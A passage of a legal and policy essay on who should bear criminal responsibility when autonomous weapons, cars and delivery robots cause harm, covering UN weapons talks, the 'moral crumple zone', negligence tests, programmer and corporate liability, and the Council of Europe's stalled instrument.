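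According to a United Nations transcript, the experts' chair later told another meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that they agreed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, although the organisation complains that Russia and the United States weakened the text. Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate put a narrow interpretation on record, denying that the report required "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. On this interpretation, a weapon could still perform functions such as navigation or self-protection autonomously, within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. One government's interpretation does not bind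 the others, but it shows that a state could accept the agreed words without accepting that a person must always watch the weapon.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, the Los Angeles Times reported. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio. Both governments oppose binding rules and say existing law is enough. Campaigners think the two governments want fewer limits on developing the weapons.

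On 21 November the delegates agreed on a compromise. A group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The delegates chose the word "develop" because some would not accept "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate.

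The United States and Russia object mainly to binding rules. Neither government blocked the September report, which refers to human control. This suggests that states can easily accept the principle as long as nobody has to specify who must do what, and when.

### What the penal lawyers resolved

The International Association of Penal Law (AIDP) has been less cautious, adopting a resolution on autonomous weapons at its colloquium in Opatija in December 2023. According to AIDP's *International Colloquia*, the association's congress approves such resolutions without further debate, and this one appears among the resolutions of the June 2024 congress in Paris.

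AIDP (2024) asks for laws requiring people to supervise the algorithms of self-learning weapons throughout their development, training, testing and use. It also asks that a person make an assessment before anyone takes any action to use an autonomous weapon. It says states should train operators about the errors and biases of their systems, and should choose weapons whose workings people can trace and explain. In the preamble, the association calls for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, by which it means those without meaningful human control.

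One of the association's reasons is that removing people may lead to more deaths, because a machine lacks feelings such as fear and compassion that can restrain a soldier. This is plausible for compassion, but fear may also make a soldier shoot too soon.

The resolution equates supervision with having a human in the loop, but its wording, at least in the Croatian version, does not make clear whether a person must assess every attack or only the decision to deploy the weapon. If assessment before deployment is enough, the requirement resembles what Türkiye was prepared to accept. The demand for supervision during use seems to go further, but does not specify whether the supervisor must watch live.

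The association wants criminal liability to extend beyond the supervisor to commanders, people who use the weapons unlawfully, and companies whose mistakes or negligence cause a weapon to malfunction, resulting in human rights violations. In its view, anyone who contributed to the harm, from the designer to the end user, should be open to liability. A duty to supervise is therefore compatible with prosecuting the manufacturer.

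### Outside war

AIDP has also applied the idea of the moral agent to courtrooms. In a separate resolution on the administration of justice, it insists that humans must decide whether and how to punish someone, because a trial might otherwise become dehumanised. It would even forbid judges to use quantitative legal analysis by AI when deciding on guilt. This ban goes well beyond keeping a human in the loop, and it makes sense only if one doubts that judges would remain independent of the software's advice.

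Few civilian machines make decisions of that kind, so the case for supervising them depends more on preventing harm and ensuring that someone answers for it. Criminal lawyers tend to approach these aims through negligence. Kızılırmak's doctoral thesis, for example, discusses the human in the loop as part of the duty of care.

If supervision is part of the duty of care, whether it is required depends on the decision being made. A hospital might be negligent if it let software set a potentially fatal drug dose without a doctor's approval, but it would hardly be negligent for letting software dim the corridor lights. Supervision can also affect whether a risk is permissible, because society may tolerate a dangerous machine only if a person is there to stop it.

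Under this approach, companies don't have to pay people to watch harmless machines, but they get less guidance than a fixed rule would give them. A hospital may learn only from the judgment, after a patient has died, that a careful hospital would have asked for a doctor's approval.

### Must someone watch?

The need for someone to answer for a harm does not imply that someone must have been watching when it happened. An officer who lays a landmine on the path to a village school may be guilty of a crime when a child steps on it, even if nobody was watching the mine, because the officer's decision and knowledge are enough to establish guilt.

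Several supporters of human control accept this. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that some weapons will act faster than people can, and for these they would allow another system or process to intervene in time instead of a person. Roff also compares advanced autonomous weapons with the marine mammals that armed forces use to locate mines. A handler who fails to train or care for the animal properly can be guilty of neglecting a duty, and that failure occurs before the animal enters the water. Miller argues that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust deaths that follow when they deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable. He holds them responsible even if the weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one and no human controller could have intervened. A criminal conviction would require more than moral responsibility, but there would at least be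 someone to investigate.

Supporters can repair the argument by adding a premise about what each person knows and when. In the earlier example, a weapon circles in search of a radar, which the enemy moves beside a school after the launch. If the commander should have expected the move, she can be held responsible for launching a weapon that nobody was watching. But if she had good reason to think the radar would stay where it was, she may not be at fault. Then only someone who saw the school and let the attack go ahead could be culpable for the children's deaths, and there is no such person if nobody supervises the weapon.

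The repaired argument is sound, but it covers fewer cases. A supervisor can fairly answer for failing to prevent harm only if she could have prevented it. The danger must therefore arise, or become visible, after the launch, and a person must be able to recognise it in time to stop the weapon. A supervisor could have saved the children only under these same conditions, so the need for someone to answer for the harm adds little to the case for live supervision beyond the argument from prevention.

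A court might convict an operator even if she had only moments to decide and depended on the machine for her information. According to *Humanity in War?*, the last person involved must normally bear criminal responsibility under the Rome Statute and the German code of international crimes, for authorising the attack or for not aborting it. The usual tests of causation and intent make too little allowance for the operator's lack of time and dependence on the machine.

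## The case that supervision duties blame the wrong person

After an accident, investigators can easily identify the person who was watching the machine, because her name is on the rota. If the law gave her a duty to supervise, prosecutors already know what she should have done. Tracing the accident to a design decision that another company made years earlier is much harder. Critics of supervision duties therefore fear that courts will convict supervisors for harm that other people were better placed to prevent.

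### The moral crumple zone

The usual name for this problem, the "moral crumple zone", comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019; first version posted in 2016) describes human operators who take the moral and legal blame when a system fails, although they had little control over it. Their blame protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

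One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and more water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and the readings it did have misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

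The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a less convincing example. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough time and knowledge to recover.

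Her argument about how regulators certify autopilots is stronger. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then cannot cope, the autopilot has still worked correctly, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Although engineers have spread control of the plane among many people and machines, US aviation rules still make the pilot legally responsible for it, even while software is flying it. Courts have consistently upheld this, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016).

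Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians repeated doses because the machine wrongly indicated that it had not delivered them. Investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer's software by the time the public heard about the accidents, nearly two years after the first. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of blame immediately after a highly publicised accident, and when the machine did what its designers intended.

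She was writing about public blame, mainly in the United States, and a court may acquit someone whom the newspapers have condemned. But *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a case that did lead to criminal charges. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had switched the ship's new navigation system to manual mode because the system was prone to errors. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody who had developed or installed the system faced any known consequences. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version on its other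 destroyers.

A thorough investigation can move the blame to the company. Boeing at first blamed the pilots when two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators later found that the automated flight controls had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled the regulator about them. US prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud. All this came out only after two crashes and a congressional inquiry, and few people would investigate as thoroughly if a delivery robot killed one pedestrian.

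### Rules that people cannot reliably follow

A supervision duty can cause problems even if nobody prosecutes the supervisor. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviewed more than forty government policies. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, some emphasise that officials using an algorithm must keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input.

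An agency can easily comply with a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk click "confirm". The policies that call for discretion or meaningful input are more demanding, but Green argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that nobody had properly examined this assumption. He reviewed the research and concluded that people mostly cannot.

He also objects that human oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that an official always makes the final decision, and can blame the official when something goes wrong. One of his examples is facial recognition in Detroit, where blame shifted to the people using the software.

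If Green is right, a duty to supervise could increase total harm. Suppose supervision prevents 30% of the accidents that delivery robots would otherwise cause, but reassures a city council so much that it licenses twice as many robots. Accidents then rise by 40%, because 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. This effect is hard to prove, since nobody can observe what the council would have done without the reassurance. The extra robots would also bring extra benefits, which the council might reasonably think worth the risk.

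Michigan's system for detecting benefit fraud offers evidence for both sides. Crootof and colleagues report that it accused people of fraud and took money from their wages without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. This was not an experiment, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but human review may have prevented many false accusations. The state later agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Even so, it is still a scandal if 44% of accusations are wrong, and having a reviewer might have made the system easier to defend.

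Green studied government decisions about people, such as whom to investigate or release, and his findings may not carry over to cars and robots. An official reviewing a prediction of reoffending usually has more time than a robot's supervisor, but often cannot tell whether the prediction is right. Anyone who sees a robot rolling towards a pedestrian knows that it should stop.

### The control dilemma

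Criminal lawyers writing in German discuss a related problem, the *control dilemma*, which Kızılırmak explains by drawing on his doctoral supervisor, Eric Hilgendorf. People use a self-driving car so that they don't have to drive, but the law may require them to watch it so closely that they might as well be driving. They are still liable for how the car drives, even though they have handed that task over to it.

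According to Kızılırmak, two other lawyers, Thommen and Matjaz, argue that such a duty shifts liability from the manufacturer to a largely passive driver, who may become a scapegoat. Thommen adds that a stricter duty may not make the roads safer, because human error causes most accidents and requiring people to keep intervening could produce more of them.

Kızılırmak thinks the danger of scapegoating extends to all autonomous systems. It seems worse for employees than for car owners, because a driver who has to watch the road at least gets some benefit from the automation. With the delivery robots, the company saves the wages of many couriers, while the supervisor takes on the risk of prosecution.

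Criminal law already limits what it can demand of a human supervisor, under the principle *ultra posse nemo tenetur* (nobody is obliged to do the impossible). Kızılırmak describes a car that was parking itself in reverse when it suddenly accelerated into the vehicle behind. Even a careful driver would have had no practical opportunity to stop it. The principle rules out punishing a driver for failing to prevent such a collision, as well as imposing a duty to respond to a warning that comes too late for anyone to act on.

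Kızılırmak would narrow drivers' duty to supervise rather than abolish it, because he thinks that letting them stop paying attention altogether at high speed would exceed permissible risk under current standards. As long as drivers have no reason to think the car is malfunctioning, they must be ready to respond to its warnings and must intervene at once if they perceive a danger. They need not predict every mistake, such as how the software will read a dirty traffic sign. This seems fair to drivers, but it leaves nobody to catch a danger that the car fails to detect and the driver does not happen to notice.

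The principle also gives supervisors little protection against ordinary lapses of attention. A court will consider whether the robot supervisor could have looked at the right screen at 10.14, when the robot left the kerb. She usually could have, but that does not mean that she, or anyone else, could have watched attentively for the whole shift.

Suppose a company has 200 supervisors who each pay attention 95% of the time, and its robots get into 40 dangerous situations a year. On average, two of these will happen while the supervisor's attention has lapsed. The company can predict this but not which two supervisors will be involved, and those two may be no more careless than the other 198. Ordinary drivers face the same kind of bad luck, since many of them glance away from the road and few hit anyone. The difference is that the company designed the supervisors' job and could have made lapses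 less frequent or less dangerous.

### Saying what the supervisor is for

Crootof and colleagues take no position on whether people or machines should make a particular decision. They object to lawmakers who add a person to a system without saying why. Lawmakers often assume that the person will supply whatever the machine lacks, and overlook the new problems that arise when the two work together. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a person might have:

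- **Corrective:** to correct the machine's errors and biases, or adapt its decision to an unusual case.
- **Resilience:** to take over or shut the system down in an emergency.
- **Justificatory:** to give reasons for a decision.
- **Dignitary:** to show respect for the people whom the decision affects.
- **Accountability:** to be answerable for what happens.
- **Stand-in:** to show that someone has done something about the risks of automation.
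- **Friction:** to slow the system down.
- **Warm body:** to keep a human being in a job.
- **Interface:** to help other people use the system.

A person may have several of these roles at once, and each requires something different. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must understand it but doesn't need the power to change it. If a company only wants someone to take the blame, that person just has to be there. Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge". Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold people responsible for a decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it.

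One proposal is for lawmakers to state which role they intend the human supervisor to play or, failing that, to make companies state it. A regulator could give lighter scrutiny to companies that describe the role accurately and fine those that refuse to describe it. Courts could also presume that a company that refused had acted in bad faith.

This would help a court only if someone also checked whether the company had equipped the person for the role. Crootof and colleagues recognise that no company will admit to hiring a liability sponge. The delivery company would instead write that its supervisor was there to stop dangerous robots. Without a check, that description could make her position worse, because prosecutors could quote it as proof of the duty she had neglected.

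Crootof and colleagues therefore also recommend regulating the whole system, including screen design, training and the organisation around the supervisor. American regulators already do this to some extent for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly finds that arrangements with a human in the loop often fail for reasons outside that person's control. It recommends that British and European law, when assigning responsibility, consider how well different arrangements work, to avoid "scapegoating".

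### Putting duties on deployers and developers

Htin (2026) argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that regulators who require a task that people cannot reliably perform are "effectively mandating a breach of duty". Sometimes the supervisor will be blamed whatever she decides. A social worker who overrides an algorithm's warning about a child will face criticism if the child comes to harm, but if she follows a biased algorithm, she will face criticism for enforcing the bias. Htin also cites the fatal Uber crash of 2018, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver while Uber settled with the victim's family.

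To work out who should have done more, Htin uses a test from American civil law named after the judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

B < P × L

A precaution rarely removes the whole risk, so P should be the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm. Suppose the twenty-one delivery robots have a 5% chance of killing someone in a given year, and a court values that loss at $10 million. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. The court can then compare three precautions:

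| Precaution | Who would take it | Annual burden | Chance of a death afterwards | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch all twenty-one screens without a lapse | The supervisor | Beyond anyone's ability | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Hire two more supervisors, so that each watches seven robots | The delivery company | $120,000 | 3% | $200,000 |
| Change the software so that robots cannot learn to cut corners | The developer | $30,000 | 1% | $400,000 |

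The supervisor is not negligent for failing to watch perfectly, because no amount of effort would make that possible. The company is negligent if it doesn't hire more people, and the developer is negligent if it doesn't change the software.

If the developer changes the software first, hiring two more supervisors would still cut the risk by two-fifths, but only from 1% to 0.6%. That reduction is worth $40,000, less than the $120,000 the supervisors cost, so the company no longer has to hire them. If the company hires the supervisors first, the software change is still worth making. It cuts the remaining 3% risk by four-fifths, which is worth $240,000, eight times what the change costs. This supports Htin's view that liability should rest with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, often the developer.

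The test would not excuse everything the supervisor did. If she was watching a film on her phone, the precaution was to put the phone away, which would have taken almost no effort.

Htin thinks the burden on the human checker may be practically infinite in medicine too. A hospital may buy software because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, and a doctor can hardly check the result by looking at the same image. Htin's claim goes too far, because the doctor may be able to check the result in other ways, such as by taking a biopsy, which has a finite cost and finite risks.

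Under Htin's proposal, the company that deploys a system would have to design the supervision around what people can actually do. The software would show when its output was uncertain, and supervisors would practise dealing with its failures. In some cases the company would slow the process down. For example, judges might have to write down their reasons before seeing an algorithm's risk score.

Developers would have to show that their systems were robust and that people could oversee them. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Developers and deployers would also have to monitor systems in use and report serious failures and near misses to a central database.

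Htin writes about civil negligence, and not all of this would work in a criminal court. Presuming a developer's negligence would conflict with the presumption of innocence. A company that falls slightly short on the Hand test may owe compensation without having committed a crime. The database could be more useful to prosecutors. A developer that had read there about a dangerous fault in its robots and did not fix it could hardly claim that the next accident was unforeseeable.

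### Whether better design is enough

Supporters of human supervision can reply that a badly designed duty should be improved. For example, lawmakers can limit the number of screens a robot's supervisor has to watch and require that she receive warnings.

Htin accepts this reply, calling human oversight a starting point for governing AI. Kızılırmak accepts it too, since he considers oversight essential while autonomous systems are still new and wants to narrow the duty. Crootof and colleagues accept it in part. They want lawmakers who put a person in the loop to do it properly, but also discuss alternatives. Elish leaves the question open. She notes that automation has made flying much safer overall and suggests regulators reconsider how they certify systems that people and machines operate together.

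Green is the most sceptical. He argues that better design can improve human oversight only up to a limit, which may still be too low. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), he warned policymakers against treating even "meaningful" human involvement as a cure for algorithmic harm. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. Agencies could still use human supervisors, but they could no longer count a supervisor as a safeguard merely because she was present.

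Green's demand for evidence seems right, and it would work for delivery robots as well as government software. Before putting twenty-one robots under one supervisor, the company could stage dangerous situations at random moments in her shift and count how many she stopped in time. If she missed half of them, the company would know it needed a different arrangement, and could not plausibly say after a death that it had relied on her.

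Lawmakers could also require the company to employ enough trained supervisors and make it liable if it did not, while punishing a supervisor only if she deliberately or recklessly ignored a danger. This would meet much of the objection that supervision duties blame the wrong person. But it would weaken one of the main arguments for having a supervisor, which is that someone will then be held responsible for any harm. If the supervisor had merely looked at the wrong screen, prosecutors would have to build their case against the company or its managers, as they would if nobody had been watching.

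## The case for holding others responsible without a live supervisor

If prosecutors would have to build their case against the company or its managers anyway, a legislature might hold those parties responsible directly and not require a live supervisor. Some lawyers who favour this would hold programmers responsible, since they decide much of what a machine will do long before it hurts anyone. Others would attach duties to particular jobs and to the company as a whole. Some also accept that some harms will end without a conviction, as many accidents already do.

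### What programmers control

After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, American prosecutors dropped their investigation of the company, although federal investigators later found failings by both Uber and the safety driver. Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, thinks this outcome is typical, because people look first at whoever was using the machine and treat its programmers as too remote. She argues that programmers can also have control, because they decide how a car applies traffic rules and reacts to what its sensors detect, and those decisions take effect on the road. Programmers of weapons may be even closer to the weapons' use, since an army may need them to change the targeting settings before or even during an operation.

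Bo's test is whether a programmer could understand and foresee the danger, and whether preventing it was part of that programmer's job. She applies it to the main ways in which an autonomous car can go wrong:

| What goes wrong | Example | Is the programmer responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the software | The car cannot tell a white lorry from a bright sky | Possibly, if the design was inadequate |
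| Training data | Workers at another firm label the pictures wrongly | Probably not |
| Learning on the road | The car reacts badly to something because of what it learned in use | Only if the programmer could have foreseen that risk |
| The controls | A poor dashboard leaves the driver unaware of a danger | No, because designing it is someone else's job |
| Messages from other cars | Another car sends false data | No |
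| Hacking | Stickers on a road sign make the car ignore the speed limit | Only if the programmer should have expected the attack and guarded against it |
| Bystanders | A pedestrian slips and falls in front of the car | No, if nobody could have expected it |

Bo is rather lenient in assuming that programmers do not yet know enough about the reliability of their data to have a duty to check it, though she expects this to change. An engineer who trains a car on a million labelled pictures can check a few hundred of them first. If one in twenty is mislabelled, he would struggle to argue that the errors were unforeseeable.

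### Convicting a programmer

Suppose prosecutors charge the engineer who designed how the delivery robots learn their routes. He rewarded them for saving time but did not penalize them for leaving the marked crossing, and one of them cut across the corner and killed a pedestrian. Legal systems test causation in different ways, and Bo draws on several of these tests, which together give the prosecution a series of things to prove.

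The prosecution must show that the death would not have happened without the engineer's conduct. This is easy to show, since a robot with no reward for speed would probably have kept to the crossing. But the test is too broad, because the death also would not have happened without the manager who bought the robots or the customer who ordered the parcel.

The prosecution must therefore also show that the death was foreseeable. Under the Model Penal Code, an American model for state legislation, a necessary condition counts as the "proximate" cause only if the result was foreseeable. Under some German theories, the test is whether conduct of that kind generally leads to such results. Much depends on how precisely the engineer had to foresee events. An engineer who rewards a robot for speed can expect it to take short cuts, but could not have predicted this particular one. If the court demands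 foresight of the exact manoeuvre, it will acquit almost every programmer of a learning machine. Bo notes that the German theories also leave open whether to judge foreseeability by what the accused knew or by what an outside observer would have known.

The death must result from the same danger that made the engineer's conduct careless. A collision at the corner meets this requirement. If the robot had cut the corner safely and its battery had then exploded, the engineer's carelessness about the reward would not explain the death.

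Someone else's conduct may also break the chain of causation. If the manager deliberately switched off a speed limiter, the engineer might no longer be responsible. On one theory that Bo describes, responsibility depends on whether the later event came about by chance or through the accused's own act. The supervisor's inattention would then be a poor defence for the engineer if he had designed the robots assuming one person would watch twenty-one of them, since that person was bound to look away sometimes.

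Finally, Bo would hold the engineer responsible only for dangers that his own job required him to prevent. Many prosecutions would probably fail this requirement, because a robot's makers divide the work among themselves. Suppose ten teams each leave a 0.5% chance that their component will contribute to a death during the robot's working life, and each team could reasonably accept that chance. If the faults are independent, the robot has nearly a 5% chance of being involved in a death, which nobody could reasonably accept. Yet no team was careless, because only someone responsible for the whole robot could have added up the risks.

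Weapons programmers are harder to convict because negligence is not enough for a war crime. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for indiscriminate attacks, but lawyers disagree about whether the International Criminal Court can. Bo points out that if it cannot, most of the cases she expects would fall outside the law, because the programmer did not mean the weapon to hit civilians. The crime must also be connected to an armed conflict, but the programmer may have finished work in peacetime. Bo suggests that a programmer's control can continue until the software takes effect in battle. This stretches the word "control", since a programmer who left the firm two years earlier can no longer change anything.

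### Duties that come with a job

The International Association of Penal Law wants people to supervise autonomous weapons, but it accepts that with AI in general, people can intervene in the most autonomous systems only at some distance in time and place. It also accepts that part of what such systems do will remain unpredictable. Its members adopted this position in a resolution at Siracusa, Italy, in September 2022, and its congress in Paris approved the text in June 2024.

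It would therefore give specific duties to the people behind the system, starting with the owner and whoever decides how to use it for their own benefit. Designers, suppliers, distributors and users could also be liable. Each person's guarantor position would extend only as far as their competence and functions. AIDP expressly includes senior and middle managers and compliance officers, and wants the law to spell out their technical, organisational and monitoring duties.

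Guarantors would have to respond immediately to warning signs, or "red flags", by adjusting the safety measures and, if necessary, stopping the activity. Suppose the delivery robots' logs show three near misses at the same crossing on Monday. The operations manager has until Tuesday morning to close that crossing to the robots. He doesn't need fast reactions or unbroken attention, so his duty is much easier to fulfil than the supervisor's. But this duty can't prevent a fatal accident that happens without any earlier warning signs.

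A company might also avoid red flags by not recording near misses. AIDP anticipates something like this, and holds that anyone who assesses the risks of an AI system must take into account that it will do things nobody can predict in detail. They must therefore have adequate, up-to-date measures for monitoring it and preventing harm. The owner or head of the organisation is responsible for these measures. The manager could not defend himself merely by saying that the robot had surprised him, because the precautions were required in case it did.

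AIDP insists that nobody should be guilty of negligence merely for contributing to a harm, which must also have been foreseeable and avoidable. But it also says that negligence can relate less to the specific event than to a failure of organisation. These statements are hard to reconcile. Suppose nobody had read the robots' logs for a year, but the robot that killed the pedestrian had never cut a corner before. The head of the company ran it badly, but a homicide conviction would ignore the fact that reading the logs would not have saved the pedestrian.

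An offence of breaching the duty would avoid this difficulty. According to Huq's survey of the debate about AI and criminal liability, Abbott and Sarch, who reject punishing AI itself, propose something similar. A statute would give duties to a designated "Responsible Person" and punish negligent or reckless breaches. Prosecutors could then charge the person who left the logs unread without having to link this to a death. A company might appoint a junior employee as a scapegoat, so the statute should require the designated person to have the power to take the robots off the street.

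### Organisational fault

AIDP would also punish the company, under what it regards as a new model of corporate liability. A court could convict a company whose precautions were missing or inadequate if the AI system caused the harm while acting in the company's interest or for its benefit. The court would not need to identify a guilty employee. This deals with the problem of the ten teams, because the company should have made sure that someone added up the risks.

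AIDP opposes strict liability, so in its view a company that took adequate precautions should be acquitted even if its robot killed someone. A court needs standards to decide whether precautions were adequate. AIDP therefore wants legislators to regulate fields such as autonomous vehicles and surgical robots before they reform the criminal law, or at least at the same time. Without such standards, prosecutors and the company would each bring experts to argue about what a careful operator would have done, and the company's experts would often be better informed.

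The proposed penalties include fines, bans on the activity and temporary public supervision of the company. Courts could also confiscate the AI system, which would remove a dangerous machine from use without treating it as a person. A temporary ban on running robots may do more to change a company's behaviour than a fine it has already budgeted for.

### The negligence dilemma

All these duties need a limit, because people who release a learning machine know it may hurt someone but cannot know how. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) call this the "negligence dilemma" in their *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems* for the Council of Europe. Either nobody is negligent, because the machine acted on its own, or everyone involved is, because they all knew something might go wrong.

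They reject the excuse with an analogy. If a zoo manager lets a tiger out of its cage and it kills people in the street, he cannot defend himself by saying that tigers are uncontrollable. He should have kept it in the cage for that very reason. Likewise, the people behind an AI system have a duty to take care because it is unpredictable.

But the analogy does not justify convicting them whenever an accident happens. Releasing a tiger into the street benefits nobody, so it is careless whatever precautions the manager takes. Delivery robots and self-driving cars are useful, so Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez suggest that states might punish only people who did not follow state-of-the-art standards or did not take reasonable measures to control the risks. Gless and her colleagues suggested much the same limit in 2016.

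The requirement of reasonable measures is important because companies largely determine the state of the art in a new industry, and they may all be careless in the same way. If every maker of delivery robots let one person watch twenty-one robots, a court should still be able to find the practice unreasonable.

Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez also discuss exempting "socially acceptable" risks from criminal liability. Their example is a useful chatbot that gives false and possibly defamatory information once in 10,000 uses. The same rate would be unacceptable for delivery robots. If twenty-one robots each crossed a road every two minutes and injured someone once in 10,000 crossings, they would injure someone about every sixteen hours. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the error rate, how serious the harm is, and how often people run the risk.

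### Permissible risk

German criminal lawyers call the same limit permissible risk. Someone who stays within it is not negligent even if harm results, and it is right that nobody is blamed. Kızılırmak asks whether the benefits of autonomous systems can make their remaining risks permissible, so that nobody is liable for the harm. He discusses how to balance risks against benefits and how much risk society is willing to tolerate, and treats compliance with technical norms as a sign of due care.

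Even when a machine is safer than what it replaces, the risk it poses is permissible only once the company behind it has taken reasonable precautions. Suppose motorcycle couriers kill two people a year in a city and robots doing the same work would kill one. The lower death toll is a good reason to allow the robots, but it is no defence for a company that could have prevented the remaining death with a cheap software update.

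Kızılırmak also asks whether permissible risk covers the atypical dangers of AI. People may accept that drivers sometimes brake too late, because they know they might do it themselves. They may be less willing to accept a car that drives into a stationary fire engine in broad daylight, even if such cars cause fewer deaths overall. A legislature could reasonably take this into account, but banning the safer cars for that reason would lead to more deaths.

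### Is a gap a reason to change the law?

The Law Commission of England and Wales, the official body that reviews the law and recommends reforms, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. According to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, the commission was concerned about cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm an AI system causes, but did not regard every such case as a failure of the law.

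Huq describes two of the commission's examples. In one, an autonomous robot injures a child although its developer and the company using it took extensive safety precautions. They may have foreseen that the robot could hurt someone, but they were not negligent if they took all reasonable precautions. In the other, an AI system makes false statements to investors without anyone at the company knowing. The company may not be guilty of a crime if the offence requires knowledge or recklessness.

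The commission points out that the law has never imposed liability for every harm. In its view, a gap therefore justifies reform only if it is unacceptable given what civil and criminal liability are for.

By that standard, the investors' case is a stronger argument for reform than the child's. Nobody did anything wrong in the child's case, and a criminal conviction would serve little purpose, although the family may still need compensation. A salesman who knowingly made the same false statements to the investors would have been guilty of fraud. By replacing him with software, the company has removed the person a court could convict, and it may still keep the money. It also has a reason not to check the software's statements. Organisational fault would fit this case well, because a court could convict the company for failing to check them even if no employee knew they were false.

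Matthew Lavy, the lawyer who led the drafting of a report on the current law, thinks someone can usually be held liable in practice. He told the Law Gazette that a user has normally decided to deploy the AI for some purpose, and that this decision is usually the cause of the harm. This may be enough for a civil claim, but for the fraud, prosecutors would still have to show what the user knew or what risk they consciously took.

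### What became of the Council of Europe's plan

Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez wrote their paper to help the Council of Europe prepare a legal instrument on criminal liability and AI. The project grew out of earlier work on automated technologies, for which the Council had set up a working group of fifteen member states to examine the criminal law, particularly on self-driving vehicles.

The Council of Europe's committee on crime problems was supposed to have a draft by the end of 2025. It postponed the work after discussing shortages of staff and money and parallel negotiations in the European Union (Council of Europe, 2025). The Council's *List of Decisions* (2025) gives the end of 2027 as the new deadline and reports that twenty-seven states answered a questionnaire about their laws.

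In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Belgian government said it expected most intentional offences involving AI to go unpunished unless someone had expressly used or programmed the system to commit them. It was also unsure when a user with only partial control would be guilty of negligence. It had taken no measures to address that question and wanted to evaluate the subject before deciding on any reform.

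On 18 December 2025 the working group concluded that the subject was too broad for a general instrument, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2026). It decided to concentrate on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI. In February 2026 a majority confirmed that the group would write a recommendation, which does not bind governments, instead of a treaty. The members discussed a first draft in May and planned to go through a revised version section by section in October.

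Figures in Peralta Gutiérrez (2026), *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law*, help explain the choice. Half of the states that answered the earlier questionnaire reported investigations or court cases involving AI, and almost 80% of the offences they reported concerned sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. It was sensible to start with crimes that the police were already investigating. But people who make such images usually do so on purpose, so the new recommendation will not resolve the negligence dilemma. For now, each country has to deal with that dilemma itself. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, compare the models that Singapore, France and the United Kingdom have each developed for automated vehicles.

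### Punishing too late, or punishing nobody

Supporters of live supervision can object that all these approaches come too late for the victim. A court may convict the engineer or fine the company only after a pedestrian has died, while a supervisor might have prevented the death.

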